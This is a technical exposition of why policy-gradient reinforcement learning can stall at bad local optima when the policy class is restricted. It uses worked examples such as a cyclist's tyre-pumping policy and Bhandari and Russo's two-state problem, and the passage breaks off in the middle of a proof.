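# Local optima in policy-gradient learning over restricted policy classes

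## Policies, costs and stationary points

Policy-gradient methods are reinforcement learning algorithms that improve a rule for choosing actions, called a *policy*, through many small corrections. Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, where each decision brings an immediate cost and also changes the situation in which the next decision is made. A policy assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to each situation, and it depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. The algorithm works out how the long-run cost would change if each parameter moved slightly, shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the cost, then repeats the process. Operations researchers have used these methods to set stock levels and redeploy ambulances, roboticists to control movement, and AI companies to train language models further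 after their initial training.

A well-known weakness of policy-gradient methods is that long-run cost is rarely a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the parameters. When the cost has several local minima, small downhill steps tend to end at the nearest one, even if another is lower. For a long time, general theory guaranteed only that the steps would settle where no small change helps, and it gave almost no information about how good such a point is. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) aims to fill that gap. The quality of these points depends largely on which policies the parameters can express.

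### States, costs and a bicycle tyre

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a cost $g(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ next. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 gives later costs less weight, so a cost incurred $t$ periods from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. One can interpret $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the process ends in any given period.

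A cyclist rides to work every day. Each morning the tyre is either firm or soft, and a soft tyre adds two minutes to the ride. In the evening the cyclist can pump the tyre, which takes two minutes and guarantees that it is firm the next morning. If the cyclist doesn't pump it, a firm tyre is soft the next morning with probability 1/4, and a soft one stays soft. Let $\gamma = 0.8$.

The *cost-to-go* $J_\pi(s)$ of a policy $\pi$ is the expected discounted total cost of following it from state $s$:

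$$J_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t g(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big].$$

For a cyclist who never pumps, a soft tyre means two minutes a day for ever, so $J(\text{soft}) = 2/(1-0.8) = 10$. From a firm tyre the figure is 5. The *Q-function* $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted cost of taking action $a$ now and following $\pi$ afterwards. For the policy of never pumping it has these values:

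| Tyre this morning | Leave it tonight, never pump later | Pump tonight, never pump later |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | 5 | 6 |
| Soft | 10 | 8 |

So a single evening's pumping pays when the tyre is soft and wastes a minute, on balance, when it is firm.

A policy-gradient method needs one number to lower, not one number per state. It therefore averages over a *starting distribution* $\rho$, from which it draws the first state of each run. Following Bhandari and Russo, the *per-period cost* is

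$$\ell(\pi)=(1-\gamma)\sum_s \rho(s)J_\pi(s).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ turns a discounted total into a discounted average. The same number comes out of the *occupancy measure*, the discounted share of time that the policy spends in each state:

$$\eta_\pi(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s).$$

The per-period cost $\ell(\pi)$ also equals the sum over states of each state's share times the policy's cost there. If the cyclist starts with a firm tyre and never pumps, each state has a share of one half, so the per-period cost is $\tfrac12\cdot 0+\tfrac12\cdot 2=1$ minute, which agrees with $0.2\times 5$.

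### Complete and restricted classes

The *policy class* is the set of policies that the chosen parameters can express. A *complete* class contains every stationary randomised policy, meaning every policy whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. The obvious way to build a complete class is to keep a separate probability for each pair of state and action. A *restricted* class leaves out some of these policies.

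Policy classes are usually restricted. A system described by twenty yes-or-no readings has over a million states, too many to tune a separate rule for each. Programmers instead compute a few features of the state and let the action probabilities depend on those, or they use a neural network with far fewer parameters than there are states. They may also merge similar states and use the same action probabilities in all of them. Sometimes limited observation forces this merging. *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (DeWeese and Qu, 2026) lists problems where the decision-maker observes only part of the state, and problems such as traffic control where each of several cooperating agents observes only its own surroundings. Other restrictions reflect what is known about good policies. In Bhandari and Russo's inventory problem, a good policy orders up to a target level, so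 it makes sense to search only over target levels.

A finite problem always has a single policy that is optimal from every state. A class that contains such a policy is *realisable*. The lowest-cost policy in a class is the *best-in-class* policy, whether or not the class is realisable.

The tyre problem shows the difference. The class of policies that leave firm tyres alone and pump soft ones with probability $\theta$ is restricted but realisable, because $\theta=1$ is optimal overall. From a firm start, it lowers the per-period cost from 1 to 2/3. Now suppose the cyclist doesn't check the tyre and pumps with the same probability $\theta$ every evening. From a firm start, the lowest-cost setting is $\theta\approx 0.08$, with a cost of about 0.98, barely better than never pumping. From a soft start, it is $\theta\approx 0.28$. The best policy in a class can therefore depend on the starting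 distribution, whereas a policy that is optimal from every state is optimal for every starting distribution. Gradient descent still finds the best policy in each of these classes, because the cost is convex in $\theta$. The second class does worse only because it excludes the better policies.

### The gradient of long-run cost

Changing a policy changes both the actions taken in each state and how often each state comes up. The *performance difference lemma*, a short identity from Sham Kakade and John Langford, lets us compute the policy gradient without the seemingly awkward step of differentiating the state frequencies.

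Write $Q_\pi(s,\pi')$ for the average of $Q_\pi(s,a)$ when $\pi'$ picks the action. Compare a new policy $\pi'$ with an old one $\pi$ from some state $s_0$. Inserting a single step of $\pi'$ followed by $\pi$ splits the difference in two:

$$J_{\pi'}(s_0)-J_\pi(s_0)=\big[Q_\pi(s_0,\pi')-J_\pi(s_0)\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[J_{\pi'}(s_1)-J_\pi(s_1)\big],$$

where $s_1$ is the state to which $\pi'$ leads. The last term is the original difference, one period later. Splitting it again and again, then averaging over $\rho$ and multiplying by $1-\gamma$, gives the lemma:

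$$\ell(\pi')-\ell(\pi)=\sum_s \eta_{\pi'}(s)\big[Q_\pi(s,\pi')-J_\pi(s)\big].$$

The bracket is the gain or loss from using $\pi'$ for one step only. The weights are the occupancy measure of the *new* policy. For the cyclist who switches from never pumping to pumping soft tyres, the bracket is $8-10=-2$ when the tyre is soft and zero when it is firm. Under the new policy the tyre is soft for one sixth of the discounted time, so the cost changes by $-2/6=-1/3$, from 1 to 2/3 as before.

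Now let the new policy have parameters $\theta'$ close to the old parameters $\theta$, and differentiate the right-hand side in $\theta'$. By the product rule there are two terms, one from the change in the weights and one from the change in the bracket. But at $\theta'=\theta$ the bracket is zero in every state, since using the current policy for one step and then continuing with it changes nothing. The term with the changing weights vanishes. What remains is the *policy gradient theorem* in the form that Bhandari and Russo give it:

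$$\nabla\ell(\theta)=\nabla_{\theta'}\,\mathcal{B}(\theta'\mid\theta)\Big|_{\theta'=\theta},\qquad \mathcal{B}(\theta'\mid\theta)=\sum_s\eta_{\pi_\theta}(s)\,Q_{\pi_\theta}(s,\pi_{\theta'}).$$

The function $\mathcal{B}$ is the *one-step objective*: the cost of using the new policy for one step and the old one afterwards, averaged over the old policy's occupancy measure. The weights and the one-step costs must both be differentiable in the parameters for the argument to hold. Most textbooks instead write the theorem as an average of $Q_\pi(s,a)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ over the states and actions that the policy produces. That version suits estimation from simulated runs, but it applies only to randomised policies and obscures the link with the one-step problem on which most of the theory depends.

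The theorem equates slopes and nothing more. For the cyclist who pumps soft tyres with probability $\theta$, starting from $\theta=0$ and a firm tyre, the one-step objective is $7.5-\theta$, while the true per-period cost is

$$\ell(\theta)=\frac{1+\theta}{1+2\theta}.$$

The one-step objective and the true cost both have slope $-1$ at $\theta=0$. Moving from $\theta=0$ to $\theta=1$ lowers the one-step objective by 1 but the true cost by only a third, because a cyclist who pumps has soft tyres less often and so has fewer chances to reduce the cost.

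*Policy iteration*, a classical dynamic programming algorithm, computes the current policy's Q-function and switches in each state to an action that minimises it. If the class is complete and every state has positive weight, this is the same as minimising the one-step objective exactly. For the cyclist who never pumps, it picks the smaller entry in each row of the table above (leave if firm, pump if soft) and reaches the optimum in one iteration. In general, the new policy costs no more than the old one from any state, and strictly less from some state unless the old one was already optimal. A finite problem has finitely many deterministic policies, so the process ends at an optimal one.

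Policy iteration thus jumps to the minimum of the one-step objective, while policy-gradient methods take a small step down the slope of the same objective. In a restricted class the jump may be impossible because, as DeWeese and Qu point out, the policy that minimises the Q-function in every state may lie outside the class. The cyclist who never feels the tyre has this problem, since the minimising policy treats firm and soft tyres differently. The small step is still available, which is much of the appeal of gradient methods.

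### Where gradient descent stops

Let $f$ be a differentiable cost function on a closed convex set $X$ of allowed parameters. A point is a *global minimum* if no point of $X$ is cheaper, and a *local minimum* if no point of $X$ in some small neighbourhood is cheaper. It is a *stationary point* if no feasible direction lowers the cost to first order:

$$\langle\nabla f(x),\,x'-x\rangle\ge 0\quad\text{for every } x'\in X.$$

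In the interior of $X$ every direction is feasible, so the condition reduces to $\nabla f(x)=0$. At a stationary point on the boundary, the gradient can be nonzero. For example, when the cyclist pumps every soft tyre, $\theta=1$ and the slope of the cost is $-1/9$. Increasing $\theta$ further would lower the cost, but a probability cannot exceed 1, so the point is stationary. It is also the global minimum. The slope is also negative at $\theta=0$, but there $\theta$ can increase, which lowers the cost, so $\theta=0$ is not stationary.

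Every local minimum is a stationary point, but a stationary point may also be a local maximum or a saddle point, where second-order terms make the cost rise in some directions and fall in others.

With constraints, the usual algorithm is projected gradient descent: take a step of size $\alpha$ against the gradient, then move to the nearest allowed point. Suppose the gradient cannot change faster than some constant $L$ times the distance moved, which is what "smooth" means here, and let $\alpha\le 1/L$. Then each step satisfies

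$$f(x_{k+1})\le f(x_k)-\Big(\frac1\alpha-\frac L2\Big)\|x_{k+1}-x_k\|^2.$$

The cost never rises, and it falls by an amount tied to the length of the move. If the cost has a lower bound, the moves must therefore shrink towards zero, and a point that the projected step leaves in place is stationary. Bhandari and Russo also assume that the set of points below any given cost is bounded, so the iterates have at least one limit point, and every limit point is stationary. *Escaping Saddle Points in Constrained Optimization (2018)*, a paper on general non-convex problems, gives a bound of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ on the number of steps needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of satisfying the stationarity condition.

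Saddle points are less of a concern without constraints, because gradient descent from a random start avoids them with probability one under standard conditions. With constraints, this guarantee can fail. *Convergence to Second-Order Stationarity for Constrained Non-Convex Optimization (2018)* gives an example with a single linear constraint in which projected gradient descent converges to a saddle point from a whole region of starting points. This matters for policies because action probabilities are inherently constrained. In any case, these theorems concern only the local shape of the cost surface where the algorithm stops, and they don't limit how much lower the cost may be at some distant point.

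All of this assumes exact gradients, but in practice the algorithm estimates them from simulated runs, which adds noise. Under regularity conditions and suitably shrinking step sizes, most noisy versions of the algorithm converge to the same limits, so the noise does not cause bad stationary points.

### Why a run can stall

A policy-gradient run can stop improving at a bad policy for three different reasons. They are easy to confuse because all three produce a flat cost curve.

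**Poor coverage of states.** In a complete class with two actions, let $\pi(s)$ be the probability of the second action $b$ in state $s$, and let $a$ be the other. The policy gradient theorem then gives

$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial\pi(s)}=\eta_\pi(s)\,\big[Q_\pi(s,b)-Q_\pi(s,a)\big].$$

If the policy never reaches a state $s$, then $\eta_\pi(s)=0$ and changing the policy's action there contributes nothing to the gradient. A cyclist who starts with a firm tyre and pumps it every evening never has a soft one, so the gradient can't correct a bad habit with soft tyres. This can produce a true local minimum even in a complete class, as Bhandari and Russo show with a chain of states in which only the state at the far end has a low cost. A starting distribution $\rho$ that gives every state positive probability avoids this problem, since $\eta_\pi(s)\ge(1-\gamma)\rho(s)$ for every policy.

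How wide that distribution must be is partly debatable. Stachurski, Yang and Yang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming*, object that broad starting distributions take a lot of computation to evaluate, and that the usual conditions on them are hard to check because those conditions depend on the unknown optimal policy. They prove that a policy that is the best of all policies from one state is optimal from every state if its dynamics are strongly irreducible (for finitely many states, this means it eventually gets from any state to any other). The cyclist's problem has such an optimal policy. But the theorem requires a policy that is already a global optimum for the chosen starting state, so it does not help an algorithm that has stopped at a merely stationary point.

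**A parameterisation that flattens the gradient.** Most programs do not adjust probabilities directly. They adjust unconstrained scores and convert them to probabilities with the *softmax* function, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of its score. With a separate score $\theta_{s,a}$ for every state and action the class is complete, apart from policies that give some action a probability of exactly zero, which it can only approach. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, work out the gradient. In terms of costs it is

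$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial\theta_{s,a}}=\eta_\pi(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,\big[Q_\pi(s,a)-J_\pi(s)\big].$$

Because of the extra factor $\pi(a\mid s)$, an action that would be a great improvement has little effect on the parameters if the policy almost never takes it. Suppose the cyclist's probability of pumping a soft tyre is computed from a single score in this way and equals 0.001. The slope of the cost with respect to the probability is still close to $-1$, but with respect to the score it is about $-0.001$. The policies are the same in both cases, but the algorithm measures its steps on a different scale.

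Agarwal and colleagues prove that softmax gradient steps on a complete class eventually converge to the optimum, provided that the steps are small enough and every state has positive starting probability. But convergence can be very slow. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) construct problems in which the number of steps needed is at least of the order of the number of states raised to a power that grows exponentially in $1/(1-\gamma)$, even with exact gradients, a benign initial policy and a well-spread starting distribution.

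Policy gradient can be exponentially slow even with a single state. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, study such a problem with separate softmax scores, exact gradients and a reward to maximise. The initial policy picks a best response with probability at least 1/6. Even so, the expected reward can rise steadily while the probability of a best response collapses, and it then takes a number of steps exponential in $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ to get within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum and stay there. Huang and colleagues call this "coverage collapse", where coverage means the probability of good responses, not of states. They attribute it to the non-concavity of the reward objective, noting that the usual pretraining loss is well behaved under the same softmax. That explanation seems incomplete, because with a single state the expected reward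 is linear in the probabilities, and the non-concavity appears only when the objective is combined with the softmax.

The last cause, the shape of the cost over the policy class, remains even when coverage is full, gradients are exact and the parameters are the action probabilities themselves. In a restricted class, a change that would help in one state may force a harmful change in another. Every small move from the current policy may then raise the cost, although a large move would lower it. Bhandari and Russo's two-state problem has such a local minimum even though its policy class contains the optimal policy. Rescaling the parameters cannot remove this minimum, because two parameterisations have the same local minima if they express the same policies and translate continuously into each other.

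## The two-state example of a bad local minimum

Bhandari and Russo's problem has two states, left and right, and two actions, which send the decision-maker to the left or the right state for the next period. The costs are:

| Current state | Go left | Go right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 2 |
| Right | 2 | 0 |

From the right state, the best plan is to stay, which costs nothing. From the left state, moving right immediately costs 2, with no further cost. Waiting one period before moving costs $1+2\gamma$, and never moving costs $1/(1-\gamma)$. Both exceed 2 when the discount factor $\gamma$ is above 1/2, so the optimal policy then goes right in both states.

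Bhandari and Russo consider only policies that go right with the same probability $\theta$ in both states. This restriction seems reasonable because the best action is the same in both. Such policies would suit a *bandit* problem, which has only one state, so every decision has the same options and costs. The class is restricted because it excludes policies that treat the two states differently, but it is realisable because $\theta=1$ is optimal among all policies.

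### The cost curve

After the first period, the current state is just the previous action. The cost of a later period therefore depends on two independent draws, the previous action and the present one. Two lefts cost 1, two rights cost 0, and one of each costs 2 in either order, so the expected cost is

$$(1-\theta)^2+2\cdot 2\theta(1-\theta)=1+2\theta-3\theta^2.$$

In the first period the starting distribution sets the state. If a run starts in the right state with probability $m$, its first period costs $(1-m)(1+\theta)+2m(1-\theta)$ on average. The per-period cost gives the first period a weight of $1-\gamma$ and all later periods together a weight of $\gamma$. Adding the two parts gives

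$$\ell(\theta)=1+(1-\gamma)m+\big[(1+\gamma)-3(1-\gamma)m\big]\theta-3\gamma\theta^2.$$

DeWeese and Qu use $\gamma=0.8$ and $m=0.4$, for which $\ell(\theta)=1.08+1.56\,\theta-2.4\,\theta^2$:

| $\theta$ | Per-period cost | Discounted total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.08 | 5.40 |
| 0.1 | 1.21 | 6.06 |
| 0.325 | 1.33 | 6.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.26 | 6.30 |
| 0.65 | 1.08 | 5.40 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 1.20 |

The cost curve is a downward-opening parabola with its peak at $\theta=0.325$, and gradient descent moves away from the peak on either side. With a step size of 0.1, a run from $\theta=0.35$ reaches 1 in nine steps, while a run from $\theta=0.30$ reaches 0 in seven. The second run stays at 0, where the cost is 4.5 times the optimum. The slope there is $+1.56$ and $\theta$ is a probability that cannot go below zero, so no feasible direction lowers the cost. Only policies with $\theta>0.65$ have a lower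 cost than $\theta=0$.

The same trap occurs for any starting distribution when $\gamma$ exceeds 1/2. The slope at $\theta=0$ is $(1+\gamma)-3(1-\gamma)m$, which is smallest when every run starts in the right state ($m=1$). In that case it equals $4\gamma-2$, which is positive when $\gamma>1/2$. The policy $\theta=1$ is optimal above the same threshold, so the trap is guaranteed for the values of $\gamma$ at which the restricted class seems justified.

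The starting distribution affects only how many initial values of $\theta$ lead there. The peak is at

$$\theta_{\text{peak}}=\frac{(1+\gamma)-3(1-\gamma)m}{6\gamma}.$$

For $\gamma=0.8$ the peak ranges from 0.375, if every run starts on the left, to 0.25, if every run starts on the right. As $\gamma$ tends to 1, the first period matters less and the peak tends to 1/3 for every $m$, so in the limit a third of the interval leads to $\theta=0$. The penalty for ending there grows without limit, since always going left costs $1/(1-\gamma)+m$ in total and always going right costs $2(1-m)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, always going left costs at least 100 and always going right costs at most 2.

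### The slope, state by state

At $\theta=0$ the policy always goes left. Its cost-to-go is 5 from the left state and $2+0.8\times5=6$ from the right state. Going right once from the left state costs 2 and leads to the right state, so its Q-value is $2+0.8\times6=6.8$, which is 1.8 more than going left. Going right once from the right state costs nothing immediately, so its Q-value is $0.8\times6=4.8$, which is 1.2 less than going left.

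The policy spends 0.92 of its discounted time in the left state. The other 0.08 comes entirely from runs that start on the right, which leave after one period. By the policy gradient theorem,

$$\ell'(0)=0.92\times1.8-0.08\times1.2=1.656-0.096=1.56.$$

(DeWeese and Qu's version has weights of 4.6 and 0.4, because they do not multiply by $1-\gamma$.)

The term from the right state has the helpful sign, but it is small because the policy rarely visits that state. A different starting distribution, even a broad one that covers both states, would not change the outcome. If every run started on the right, the policy would still leave at once and spend 0.8 of its discounted time on the left, and the slope would be $0.8\times1.8-0.2\times1.2=1.2$.

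### Separate parameters remove the trap

If the policy can instead go right with probability $p$ in the left state and $q$ in the right state, the two terms of the slope become separate partial derivatives. At $p=q=0$ they are $+1.656$ for $p$ and $-0.096$ for $q$. The positive derivative keeps $p$ at zero, but raising $q$ lowers the cost, so the earlier local minimum is no longer a stationary point.

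There is no new trap elsewhere either, provided that runs can start in both states. Let $\delta$ be the cost-to-go from the right state minus the cost-to-go from the left. Going right instead of left changes the Q-function by $1+\gamma\delta$ in the left state and by $-2+\gamma\delta$ in the right state. Subtracting the two equations for the cost-to-go gives

$$\delta=\frac{1-p-2q}{1-\gamma(q-p)}.$$

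This is never more than 1, so $-2+\gamma\delta$ is always negative. Raising $q$ therefore always lowers the cost, and every stationary point must have $q=1$. With $q=1$, the change in the left state is

$$1+\gamma\delta=\frac{1-2\gamma}{1-\gamma+\gamma p},$$

which is negative when $\gamma>1/2$. Raising $p$ then lowers the cost as well, so the only stationary point is the optimum, $p=q=1$.

When $p$ and $q$ can vary separately, gradient descent starting from the bad local minimum with $\gamma=0.8$ corrects the two states in turn. Going right from the left state lowers the cost only once $q$ passes 0.75, because below that the policy is too likely to come straight back. If the algorithm raised $q$ to 1 and then $p$, the total cost would fall steadily from 5.4 to 3.0 and then to 1.2. The shared parameter rules out this route by forcing $p=q$, and along that line the cost must rise to 6.67 before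 it can fall to 1.2.

The policy at the corner of the route goes left in the left state and right in the right state, so the agent never changes state. It is also the policy that minimises the Q-function of the always-left policy. Bhandari and Russo attribute the bad local minimum to this policy's absence from the one-parameter class, which is therefore not closed under policy improvement.

Using separate parameters removes the bad local minimum only if some runs start in the right-hand state. If none do ($m=0$), a policy that always goes left never visits that state, so $q$ has no effect on the cost and $p=q=0$ remains a local minimum. With a shared parameter, the bad local minimum exists whether or not $m$ is zero.

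### One deviation at a time

DeWeese and Qu explain the trap by looking at which sequences of actions can affect the slope. At $\theta = 0$ the policy always goes left. When $\theta$ is slightly above zero, it sometimes goes right, and each decision to go right is called a deviation here. The policy draws its actions independently, so any particular sequence with $j$ deviations has probability at most $\theta^j$. They cut the run off at a horizon so long that later costs are negligible, which leaves finitely many sequences. The slope at zero is the limit of the change in cost divided by $\theta$ as $\theta$ shrinks to zero. Sequences with two or more deviations contribute nothing to this limit, because $\theta^2/\theta$ tends to zero, so the slope depends only on sequences with at most one deviation.

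From the left state, a single deviation means paying 2 to go right and 2 to come back, with no time in between to enjoy the free state. Longer stays are better. The next table shows the extra discounted cost, compared with always going left, of going right for several periods in a row and going left ever after:

| Consecutive moves right | Extra cost from the left state |
|---|---|
| 1 | +1.80 |
| 2 | +0.84 |
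| 3 | +0.07 |
| 4 | −0.54 |
| for ever | −3.00 |

A visit to the right must last four moves to offset its cost. At $\theta=0.01$, the probability that four given decisions are all to move right is one in a hundred million. Only the term $-2.4\,\theta^2$ in the cost curve reflects the benefit of repeated deviations, and this term is negligible when $\theta$ is near zero but becomes decisive as $\theta$ approaches one.

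DeWeese and Qu call the policy gradient "myopic" for this reason, and they address the problem by holding each sampled choice for several periods. Here "myopic" means that the gradient measures the effect of changing one decision while all the others stay the same. It does not mean short-sighted about time, since the Q-function includes an action's consequences over the whole future.

That limitation cannot be the whole explanation, because it is also present with separate parameters, where the bad local minimum disappears. DeWeese and Qu accept that one-step comparisons can suffice when the policy class is complete and the starting distribution is broad. In the two-state problem, staying right when already there is a useful single deviation, but the shared parameter ties it to a harmful deviation in the left state.

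Sharing a parameter is not enough to create a trap either. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) shows this with an example that has rewards to maximise instead of costs. Each run visits one of two states with equal probability and then ends. One parameter sets the probability $p$ of a certain action in both states. The action earns 10 in one state and loses 100 in the other, so its effects conflict much as they do in Bhandari and Russo's problem. But the expected reward, $5p-50p=-45p$, is linear in $p$, so ordinary policy gradient takes $p$ to zero, which gives the best policy in the class.

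In *On the Global Convergence and Approximation Benefits of Policy Gradient Methods*, Russo (2020) attributes bad local minima in very simple problems to the multi-period objective. The two comparisons suggest that the bad local minimum in this problem requires both actions that affect later states and a parameter that forces the policy to change in different states together.

### Would larger steps, noise or softmax help?

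With exact gradients, larger steps do not help escape the local minimum at $\theta=0$. The slope is positive everywhere between 0 and 0.325, so a step of any size from there reduces $\theta$, and a larger step only reaches 0 sooner. At $\theta=0$ the gradient step points outside the interval, and projection returns $\theta$ to 0. A line search fails for the same reason, since it changes only the length of the step and the direction is wrong.

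**Noise** can in principle carry a run over the peak. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes*, estimate how long this takes for gradient descent with a fixed step size $\alpha$. If the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ and the run must climb a barrier of height $h$, the expected number of steps grows roughly like

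$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{2h}{\alpha\sigma^2}\Big).$$

The results of 500 runs for each step size, on a two-dimensional test function with three minima, closely fitted the exponential growth. When there are several traps, the time to reach the global minimum depends on the deepest one the run may fall into, even if it is off the direct route.

In the two-state problem, the barrier above $\theta=0$ is about 0.25 high. With $\sigma=1$ and a step size of 0.05, the formula gives some 25,000 steps to escape. Halving the step size squares that number, to more than 600 million. These figures are only a rough guide, since the theorem of Azizian and colleagues assumes an unconstrained problem and noise that never vanishes. But they show why one can't rely on noise to escape, because settings large enough to escape quickly may also be too coarse for careful optimisation, and the usual practice of shrinking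 the steps makes escape less and less likely.

There is also older evidence that removing noise doesn't remove the difficulty. In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) computed exact gradients for an agent on a five-by-five grid with a good reward in one corner and a lesser one in another. About a quarter of the random initial policies still ended at the lesser reward. The policies had separate scores for each state, so a restricted class did not cause this failure. Every run began in the same corner, which suggests that the cause was poor coverage or flat gradients.

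With a softmax policy, the bad local minimum moves out to infinity. Let the probability of going right be $\theta=1/(1+e^{-\phi})$, where $\phi$ is a single score. The slope with respect to $\phi$ is $\theta(1-\theta)\ell'(\theta)$, which has the same sign as $\ell'(\theta)$. From any start below $\theta=0.325$ ($\phi\approx-0.73$), $\phi$ decreases without bound and the total cost approaches 5.4. The bad end no longer has a stationary point, but gradient descent still approaches it. Noise is even less likely to help the run escape, because the variance of the sampled gradient shrinks in proportion to $\theta$ near $\theta=0$.

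This failure differs from the slow progress of softmax with a separate score for every action. Mei and Osband describe a one-state problem with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, in which the initial policy takes the worst action 94% of the time and the best 1%. Ordinary policy gradient escapes after more than 7,000 iterations, because the best action always does better than the policy's average and so its score keeps rising. In the two-state problem, the score for going right keeps falling, so more iterations don't help.

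Mei and Osband analyse a modified update that Osband had introduced in earlier work. It gives less weight to actions that do worse than the policy's average, especially rare ones, and in its limiting form it drops all such actions. In the two-state problem with $\gamma=0.8$ and $m=0.4$, the limiting form escapes the trap. Near $\theta=0$ it discards the harmful rightward moves from the left state and keeps the useful ones from the right state, and it raises $\theta$ all the way to 1. But if every run starts on the left, it gets trapped again. In Mei and Osband's shared-parameter example it stops at $p=1/11$, whereas the ordinary gradient reaches the best policy, $p=0$. Because the modified update no longer follows the gradient of the expected reward, it can avoid some traps but can also get stuck where the ordinary gradient would not.

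**An entropy bonus** changes the objective instead of the update. Entropy measures how random a policy is, and programmers often subtract a multiple $\tau$ of it from the cost to discourage policies from becoming deterministic too early. Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst (2024), in *Behind the Myth of Exploration in Policy Gradients*, distinguish two effects of such exploration terms: they change the gradient estimates, and they can smooth the objective so that local optima disappear. The second effect is easy to calculate here. The policy is equally random in both states, so the new per-period cost is

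$$\ell(\theta)+\tau\big[\theta\ln\theta+(1-\theta)\ln(1-\theta)\big].$$

With $\tau=0.3$ the bad local minimum still exists but moves to $\theta\approx0.006$. Above $\tau\approx0.49$ it disappears, and the only minimum is close to $\theta=1$. Reducing the bonus to zero afterwards takes the policy to the optimum. On Ahmed and colleagues' grid, a bonus that decayed during training similarly cut the share of bad outcomes from a quarter to zero.

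A strong bonus works in the two-state problem partly because of the shape of the curve. The bonus pulls the policy towards a coin flip, $\theta=1/2$. Because a parabola is symmetric about its peak, more than half of the interval always slopes down to the endpoint where the curve is lower, so descent from $\theta=1/2$ leads there. For the same reason, a run that starts at $\theta=1/2$ would never reach the bad local minimum, even without the bonus.

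A small change to the costs removes this advantage. Suppose going right costs 2 until the fifth move right in a row, and is free from then on. With $\gamma$ close to 1, the per-period cost is approximately $2-(1-\theta)^2-2\theta^5$. Always going right is still optimal, but the cost now peaks near $\theta=0.55$. Starting at $\theta=0.5$ therefore leads to $\theta=0$, and so does using a strong entropy bonus that fades slowly.

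Restarting from random values of $\theta$ would still work in either version, since searching over a single parameter takes little computation. It becomes less practical as the number of parameters grows. With twenty independent copies of the original two-state problem, each with its own $\theta$, a uniformly random start would avoid all twenty bad local optima about once in 2,600 attempts.

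## Closure under policy improvement

The two-state class has a bad local minimum at the always-left policy and contains no one-step improvement of that policy. By contrast, the main theorem of Bhandari and Russo shows that if a class contains a one-step improvement of each of its members, and some milder conditions hold, gradient descent has no bad stationary point to stop at.

### Definition

A policy class is *closed under policy improvement* if, for every policy $\pi$ in the class, the class also contains a policy $\pi^+$ such that

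$$Q_\pi(s,\pi^+)=\min_a Q_\pi(s,a)\quad\text{for every state }s.$$

Policy iteration can then run without leaving the class. A single policy must be best in every state at once, and the two-state class does not meet this requirement.

Some papers, including *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), call this property "policy completeness". The name is easy to confuse with a complete class, which meets the stronger requirement of containing every policy and is therefore always closed. A closed class is always realisable, at least in a finite problem, because policy iteration from any member ends at an optimal policy inside the class.

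Neither implication runs backwards, as the earlier examples show:

| Policy class | Realisable | Closed | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist pumps with the same probability every evening | no | no | no |
| Two-state problem, one shared probability | yes | no | no |
| Cyclist leaves firm tyres alone, pumps soft ones with probability $\theta$ | yes | yes | no |
| Separate probabilities for every state | yes | yes | yes |

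The third row takes a short calculation. If the cyclist pumps soft tyres with probability $\theta$, the cost-to-go with a soft tyre exceeds the cost-to-go with a firm one by

$$\frac{1+\theta}{0.2+0.4\,\theta}$$

minutes, which falls from 5 to 3.33 as $\theta$ rises from 0 to 1. Pumping a soft tyre pays when this difference is above 2.5, and pumping a firm one pays only when it is above 10. So whatever the current $\theta$, the best one-step policy is to pump soft tyres and leave firm ones. That is the policy $\theta=1$, which belongs to the class.

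For the two-state problem with $\gamma=0.8$ and a shared $\theta$, the cost-to-go from the right state minus the cost-to-go from the left is $1-3\theta$. Going right instead of left therefore changes the Q-function by

$$1+0.8(1-3\theta)=1.8-2.4\,\theta\ \text{ in the left state},\qquad -2+0.8(1-3\theta)=-1.2-2.4\,\theta\ \text{ in the right state}.$$

The second expression is always negative, so going right is the better one-step choice in the right state. The first is positive when $\theta$ is below 0.75. The best one-step actions then differ between the states, and the policy that takes them lies outside the class. When $\theta$ is above 0.75, going right is better in both states, and $\pi^+$ is the policy $\theta=1$.

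The cost curve peaks at $\theta=0.325$, well below 0.75. Gradient descent from $\theta=0.5$ reaches the optimum even though the class doesn't contain the improved policy for the first half of the path. Closure can thus fail at a policy without gradient descent getting stuck there.

### The theorem and its proof

Bhandari and Russo's Theorem 1 has four premises:

- *Differentiability.* The one-step objective is continuously differentiable in the new policy's parameters. So is the old policy's cost-to-go when the new policy's occupancy measure supplies the weights.
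- *A well-behaved one-step objective.* For every policy in the class, each stationary point of the one-step objective is a global minimum of it over the class.
- *Closure* under policy improvement.
- *Coverage.* Every state that an optimal policy visits has positive probability under the starting distribution.

The conclusion is that a parameter setting is a stationary point of the per-period cost if and only if its policy has the lowest per-period cost of all policies, inside or outside the class.

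One direction is immediate, since a global minimum is always a stationary point. For the other, take finitely many states, let $\theta$ be a stationary point with policy $\pi$, and define the *one-step gain* in state $s$ as

$$G_\pi(s)=J_\pi(s)-\min_aQ_\pi(s,a).$$

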